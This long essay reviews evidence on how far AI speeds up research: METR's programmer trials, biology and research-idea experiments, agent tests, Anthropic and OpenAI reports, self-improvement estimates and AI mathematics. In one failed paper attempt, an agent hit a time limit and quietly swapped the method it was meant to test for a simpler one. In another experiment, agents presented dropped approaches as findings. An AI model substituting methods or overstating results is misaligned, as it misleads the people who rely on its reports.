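The best-known trial is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided for each task whether they could use AI. Some earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or finished contributions, which AI can increase by making code longer or splitting work into smaller pieces. This trial avoided that problem because the tasks were fixed before the coin flip.

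Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers had forecast that AI would save 24 percent of their time, and experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40 percent. Afterwards, the programmers still thought AI had saved them 20 percent.

The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the 19 percent slowdown is now out of date. But they misjudged their own speed, which is still a good reason to distrust self-reported gains. METR (2026), the evaluator that ran the trial, considers inaccurate answers to questions about these gains the worst problem with surveys.

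METR (2026) began the follow-up trial in August 2025 and collected more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers. By then, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less time for the 47 newcomers (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

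METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

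Selection of this kind can hide a large effect. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose such tasks would fill a fifth of a programmer's time without AI, and AI saves 4 percent of the time spent on everything else. AI would then save 21 percent of the programmer's time overall, but a trial that excludes the withheld tasks would measure a saving of only 4 percent.

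The first trial had the same weakness to some degree. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they held back important or daunting tasks, as well as large open-ended ones where AI might have helped more. An outside reanalysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tries to correct for missing tasks and programmers and estimates a speed-up of about 20 percent. It uses assumptions chosen to favour AI, so this is closer to a generous estimate than a best guess. METR thinks that AI helped these programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data provide very little evidence of how much more.

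### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistance with physical laboratory work, a harder case for AI than programming, which is done on a computer. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five standard tasks, including pipetting, growing cells and measuring RNA. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time.

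The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). With so few successes in either group, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. Growing cells was easier, and 69 percent succeeded with AI compared with 55 percent without. That difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier.

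Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes both some harm and a large benefit, but a tenfold effect is very unlikely. People with AI got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The models helped less with DNA cloning, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource.

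The trial tested beginners working without a teacher. An experienced biologist might notice the wrong sequence and get more out of the same model, or might gain nothing because they already know everything useful in the answer. The trial still gives some evidence that written advice, even from a model that does well on biology exams, does not quickly replace practice with the equipment.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

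Experiments on research proposals test whether AI could also take over choosing what to work on. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared one proposal each from 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, with proposals on the same topics from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and 79 experts scored them without knowing where they came from. The AI proposals scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

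The human proposals were not the researchers' best work. Most had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43 percent of their past ideas. The reviewers also agreed with one another only a little more often than the 50 percent expected by chance. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked high or low, the groups agreed 56 percent of the time.

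In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out the proposals, 19 from humans and 24 from AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper, and new reviewers scored the results blind.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: carried out | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: carried out |
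|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up lower on every measure, but with 43 projects that final difference is not significant when each project counts once. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but not that they were worse. The model dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But a panel that reads only proposals can still prefer ideas that turn out no better when someone tries them.

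### What money buys from agents and from people

Agents do best on problems where a computer can score every attempt. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent experiments in which agents beat human experts on such problems, including optimizing small language models and using weaker models to train stronger ones. It is hard to tell from these successes how much human effort agents could replace, partly because developers are more likely to publish good results than bad ones.

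In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed comparing agents and people by what they achieve with the same amount of money. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people would make as much progress as the agent. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. From interviews with two leading contestants and a model's estimates of the work behind each record, METR calculated that a one percent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026.

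GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no gains that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The best two models were Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5 percent faster and had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1 percent faster and had a horizon of $2,300. At METR's rate, people would have made training about 4 percent faster for $10,000. The contest's maintainer thought only 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's were good enough to adopt, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

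The horizons depend heavily on the cost of human progress. If one percent cost $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400. METR's figure may well be too low. One of the two contestants estimated that he also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records. The six records METR asked about took an average of 24 hours each, so counting this background work could double the human cost.

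The finding that the gains were small is more reliable than the dollar figures. Most of the cost came from METR having the agents run experiments on 32 chips at once, and a cheaper set-up would have cut the cost without necessarily finding larger improvements. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) argues more generally that agents usually either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all. If an agent can find only the easy improvements, a second agent of the same kind will have none left to find. Similarly, the agent in the proposal experiment generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct.

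This supports Tadepalli's point that more AI labour is no substitute for more capable AI. But the limit in METR's experiment applies to the six models it tested. As The Decoder points out, METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and later models may get past that limit.

Human progress in the contest also provides evidence about the return to research. As training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, the labour needed for each further one percent reduction stayed about the same, so ideas did not become noticeably harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

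### Agents with an open question

Much research has no score for judging whether an attempt is any good. Trehan and Chopra (2026), *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tested how far agents could get from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper with little help. Three of the four attempts, which used models from 2025, failed. In one failure, the agent hit a time limit after completing only one percent of a long training run, and it replaced the method it was supposed to test with a simpler one. The fourth attempt led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. People had chosen the four ideas, stopped most of the failed experiments and toned down the paper's claims.

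Conference acceptance is a weak measure of quality. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, gave each question to an agent, and asked the researchers who wrote each paper to grade the result. The agent could not find the answers online, and the graders had spent months on the same problems.

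One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model learned from. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

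The papers were still clear failures, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like the original authors' but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets, then presented the negative results as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human graders later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so lack of money does not explain the result.

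The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the failures, so they are less likely to be due to a quirk of one model or set-up. The graders did find a few minor results interesting.

Agents in the older experiment often failed at implementation, while those in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment managed implementation but failed at judgment. This is consistent with engineering being automated first, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show a trend.

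### From a faster task to a faster field

Controlled experiments can show that AI changed the time or quality of a particular piece of work, because they compare work on the same task with and without AI. A research project contains many kinds of work, and how much the project gains from AI depends on how the researcher's time is divided among them.

Record 34 in the NanoGPT contest took its author about 25 hours. Roughly 20 went to looking for the idea, mostly in failed attempts, and most of the rest went to tuning it. Suppose an AI tool made everything after the idea ten times faster. A trial of that work alone would show a tenfold speed-up, but the whole project would still take 20.5 hours instead of 25, which is about 1.2 times as fast.

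The same tool would speed up record 43 far more, cutting it from five hours, nearly all of them spent on tuning, to about half an hour. Together, the two projects would take 21 hours instead of 30, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Researchers might then choose more projects like record 43, which would raise the average speed-up, but the new projects might also be less valuable. Some programmers told METR that they already choose different tasks because of AI, and a trial that fixes the tasks in advance cannot measure the value of that change.

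If every project in a field looked like record 34, the tool would raise research effort by about 22 percent. With the returns to research used earlier, this would eventually produce a one-off gain of about 22 percent in AI software, or about 7 percent in technology across the whole economy.

These experiments cannot measure how AI changes the pace of a whole field, because nobody can give AI to one copy of a field and withhold it from another. They also leave out most of the ways researchers affect one another. For example, a thousand people who each run experiments faster may all need the same scarce chips, or one person's discovery may save everyone else months. The agent experiments are also limited because they test agents alone. A person who supplied the ideas and left the engineering to an agent might do much better than either would alone, and METR says a trial of such teams would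 be very informative but difficult to organize.

How much the agents' poor judgment matters depends on what drives AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the work at leading companies is answering open questions and how much is improving a known score. If most of it is improving a known score, agents could considerably speed up progress in AI software while still writing bad papers. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by separating narrow abilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs.

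They also calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating by itself only if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The index combines scores from many tests of AI models. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, and they think it has been rising. That estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and the first METR trial found that programmers could be wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

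## What AI companies report about AI doing AI research

The rough estimate of 9 percent relies on what employees of AI companies report about their own work. Outsiders rarely see how these companies use their newest models, so company records are the most direct evidence about automated AI research. But the companies choose what to count and what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

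### Code and output per person

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared production codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts only lines it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the other lines came from older automatic tools rather than people.

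This share is a poor measure of how much research is automated. An engineer who decides what to build and checks the result does essential work without writing any code, and Claude can raise its share just by writing extra code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The extra code also needs checking, and human review has become a bottleneck at the company.

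Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had objected to an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

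In METR's own survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found much smaller gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR distinguishes how much faster people work from how much more valuable their work becomes, and considers value closer to a person's contribution to AI progress. Speed estimates tend to be too high because people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not be worth doing.

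Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says the work would not have happened without Claude, so the fixes were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Asking about value has a drawback, though, because people find it harder to estimate than time.

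### Tests of engineering and judgment

Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speed-ups of real training. The comparison between models is more informative and shows very fast progress on a task with a clear score.

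The evidence on judgment is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview.

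These were moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen the next step well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Claude could therefore help researchers who had gone wrong, but the test gives little reason to let it replace them. This is consistent with the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents managed the engineering but made poor choices about what to pursue.

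### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI leading the work, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

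Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5. Anthropic rated the work from Slack messages and other internal documents, so outsiders without them cannot repeat the exercise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI assess work done by AI.

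The index measures who does the work, which is only loosely related to how fast the work goes. Suppose the 26 percent is a share of working time, this work now takes no time, and nothing else has sped up. The bottleneck formula then gives 1 / (1 − 0.26), so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise it.

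According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, by August the agents that Anthropic's employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If the reported hours include this waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 hours for every hour an employee worked.

OpenAI has published less detail. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it claims, based on its own measurements, to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete. People still direct the system and choose the research priorities.

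OpenAI also announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, but it could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent, which would mean very different things for research. Either way, the increase shows that OpenAI's researchers found the agents worth far more computing power than before.

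### An outside assessment of Anthropic's pace

The most independent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it received free use of Anthropic's models.

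METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the original index combines 37 benchmarks into one number. It allows comparisons over a long period because harder tests can measure progress when models approach full marks on the easier ones.

Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

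The estimate depends on analytical choices that have no obvious right answer, and other reasonable choices give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that the trend jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and was otherwise unchanged. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

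A faster pace is not necessarily due to AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers could have produced that change without help from AI. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not one of them. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration.

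Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 as finding that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been otherwise. This conflicts with METR's result less than it seems to, because METR's figure compares two periods and Anthropic's compares research with and without AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The true ratio is probably a little higher, since AI was already giving some help in the earlier period.

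Anthropic was also less certain than its public report suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, but the uncertainty is too large for a threshold of exactly two to be of much use.

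Readers have to take much of the assessment on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. Both reasons are credible, but outsiders still cannot check why METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, which gave it a further commercial interest in how people saw its progress.

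### What outsiders could check

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have actually automated research, or the consequences of that automation. It proposes measures of the extent of automation and of its effects on AI progress and on people's ability to oversee the work.

One of these is the capital share of research spending, the part spent on things like chips rather than staff. If machines take over research, this share should rise. An auditor could calculate it from payrolls and invoices without learning what the research was about, so companies would have less reason to keep it secret than the evidence Anthropic redacted. But the share would also rise if a company ran larger experiments with the same human researchers, so the auditor would have to separate the cost of running AI researchers from the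 cost of experiments.

Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up progress in AI's capabilities more than it speeds up safety research. Anthropic has published one relevant measurement, covering a week in July 2026, in which safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power used for AI research and about 12 percent of the part used for AI-driven research. This suggests safety research was not lagging in its use of AI, but a single week is a very small sample. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to keep publishing such measurements and to let independent evaluators monitor key ones.

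### When acceleration would sustain itself

Even a confirmed doubling of the pace would not show whether progress will keep accelerating. People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several things. For Anthropic it means an AI system that designs and builds its own successor without people. Others use it for any use of AI to improve AI, which has gone on for years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask a narrower question, which is whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for that acceleration.

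The answer depends on a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × *u* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, *u* is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *c* is the number of points AI gains for each unit rise in the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency.

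Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* at about one, since both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They estimate *c* at 6.5 by comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power, assuming that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling computing power. Either doubling would add 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points.

Suppose AI improves by one point. To gain another point with the same chips, researchers need algorithms that are about 15 percent (1/6.5) more efficient, which takes 15 percent more research effort if the return is one. The loop sustains itself if the first point increased research effort by at least that much. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

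No one has measured *u* directly, so Cunningham and colleagues infer it from staff estimates. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point added (ln 4) / 16, or about 9 percent. The same calculation using METR's survey gives a much smaller increase per point.

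| Rise in productivity over 16 points | Added by each point (*u*) | *r* × *u* × *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (METR's survey, low end) | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times (METR's survey, high end) | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12 times (needed for the condition) | 15% | 1 |

All the reported figures fall short of the threshold, and even these may be too high because they count every gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in research effort, although research also uses chips. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training models. If people contribute only a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity adds about 3 percent per point instead of 9.

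A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At a strength of 0.5, each improvement eventually leads to another half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on, so the total gain is twice the original. If outside inputs keep growing, steady progress in algorithms is at least twice as fast as it would be without the loop. METR's finding of a doubled pace is therefore compatible with an acceleration that would fade without new researchers and chips.

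The return to research may be higher than one, which could push the result over the threshold. At 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, each point would have to add only about 8 percent. The fourfold figure would then be just enough, but the figures in METR's survey would still fall well short.

Each point may also add more effort than the last. The calculation averages over more than a year, but the condition depends on what the next point would add. By late 2026, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model described themselves as about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If productivity really doubled while the index rose by less than 4.5 points, the loop was above the threshold during those months. But METR took these figures from interviews and informal Slack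 polls, which are very poor evidence for a calculation this sensitive.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate *u* without asking staff. If companies divide their research budgets to get the most research for the money, *u* equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by the percentage increase in copies of a model that one extra point is worth. Rough estimates imply that this increase is 15 to 30 percent. At the top of that range, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At the bottom, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. The formula needs the level of this spending, which OpenAI left out when it reported its hundredfold increase.

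I put little weight on whether any of these sums is above or below one. In a METR note about the paper, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Narrow gains and temporary spurts

For the loop to work, AI has to improve only at the narrow abilities that produce better algorithms. If the broad abilities that the wider economy needs depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply, the narrow abilities could improve ever faster while the broad ones do not.

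If the acceleration is narrow, it would probably be limited to tasks that are easy to check. Software, mathematics and some computational chemistry might advance quickly while messier subjects moved slowly. METR's finding of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, so it is better evidence of a narrow acceleration than of a broad one. Narrow progress could still spread, for example if an AI system optimizing benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

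Even a narrow acceleration might be temporary. If training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, efficiency can at most double. Some algorithms also have a limit. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as efficient.

A third reason is that agents may soon run out of improvements they can find. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty have formalized this as an "apple-picking" model of AI research. A more capable AI system could find improvements that earlier ones couldn't, so progress might come in bursts after each new release. METR's results from the NanoGPT contest are consistent with this account for the AI systems of mid-2026.

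METR's later assessment, by contrast, found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress at Anthropic. But the faster trend is only about a year old, and over so short a period a spurt would look much like a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording which kinds of algorithm AI research has improved most. Rapid gains only in code that can be improved up to a known limit would indicate a spurt, while gains in the basic design of models would be much stronger evidence that the acceleration could last. Anthropic has chosen not to reveal exactly what is causing its speed-up.

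## What has been observed in other sciences and in engineering

If AI mainly speeds up work that a computer can check, mathematics should speed up before chemistry, and chemistry before medicine. The evidence up to November 2026 broadly fits that order. It is much more recent for mathematics than for the laboratory sciences, where most careful studies cover AI systems from 2021 to 2025.

### Mathematics

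On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that claim full or partial solutions to open problems, and sorted them into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

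Some results came with a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Three published counts of these proofs differ, but by each of them most of the release had no machine check. Two days after the release, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported formal proofs for 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22 percent. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third of the results had them, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites OpenAI's repository for a figure of about 42 percent of the main results. The first count is of manuscripts and the others are of results, and OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs over time.

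Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew one manuscript because of a sign error and two others because they depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant, and that only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

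Few of the critics think the results are trivial. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* quotes the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin, who wrote that the release had touched every major open problem he had mentioned in public during his career. The release probably settled eight of the ten problems that the group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio had most hoped to see solved.

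Formal checking has become very fast. Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and the company said in November that the same job now takes 30 hours. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean with no conventional paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematics library certified both the statement and the proof a day after the release.

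A Lean check confirms only what the code states, so someone still has to compare the code with the problem and the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge did this for OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The team found that the code and the paper contain different arguments, though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI also claims to have settled part of the Yang–Mills problem in mathematical physics, but Peter Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) objects that the official problem statement excludes the weak kind of existence proof that OpenAI supplied.

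Human understanding is now the slowest step. The five physicists who vetted the Yang–Mills proof accepted its formal version in about two weeks, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page text. *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026) quotes Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney, who contrasts two results that Alpöge obtained with AI. Mathematicians quickly understood the first, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and saw from it that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. The second, a large advance on Hadamard matrices a month later, gave no indication of how it worked.

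This delay doesn't necessarily slow the production of theorems, because a later model can use a result that has been checked even if nobody understands it. The delay matters more when people have to decide which results are worth applying, or notice that a result answers a question in another field.

The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the field had the ideas but lacked people to work them out, and automated research should help most in that situation. Witten thinks the other half of the problem has no such groundwork and that its solution is probably far off.

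Even a correct theorem may change technology only slightly. In November OpenAI published a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used in mobile phones and medical scanners. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the number of steps for *n* data points falls from about *n* log *n* to about *n*√(log *n*). For a million points, the new method is at best about 4.5 times faster, and it will be slower in practice if each of its steps takes five times as long.

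### Chip design

Much of a chip's development also happens on a computer, but the chip eventually has to be manufactured. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained a Google system, later named AlphaChip, to decide where the large blocks of a chip should go. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers, who take months to do the same job.

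Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt Google's method and reported in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) that commercial software and an older search technique often did better. Google's developers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that the rebuilt version had skipped the training on earlier chips and used far less computing power. Both are serious defects in a replication. But outsiders can't run the comparison that would settle this, because the chips on which Google reports its best results are proprietary.

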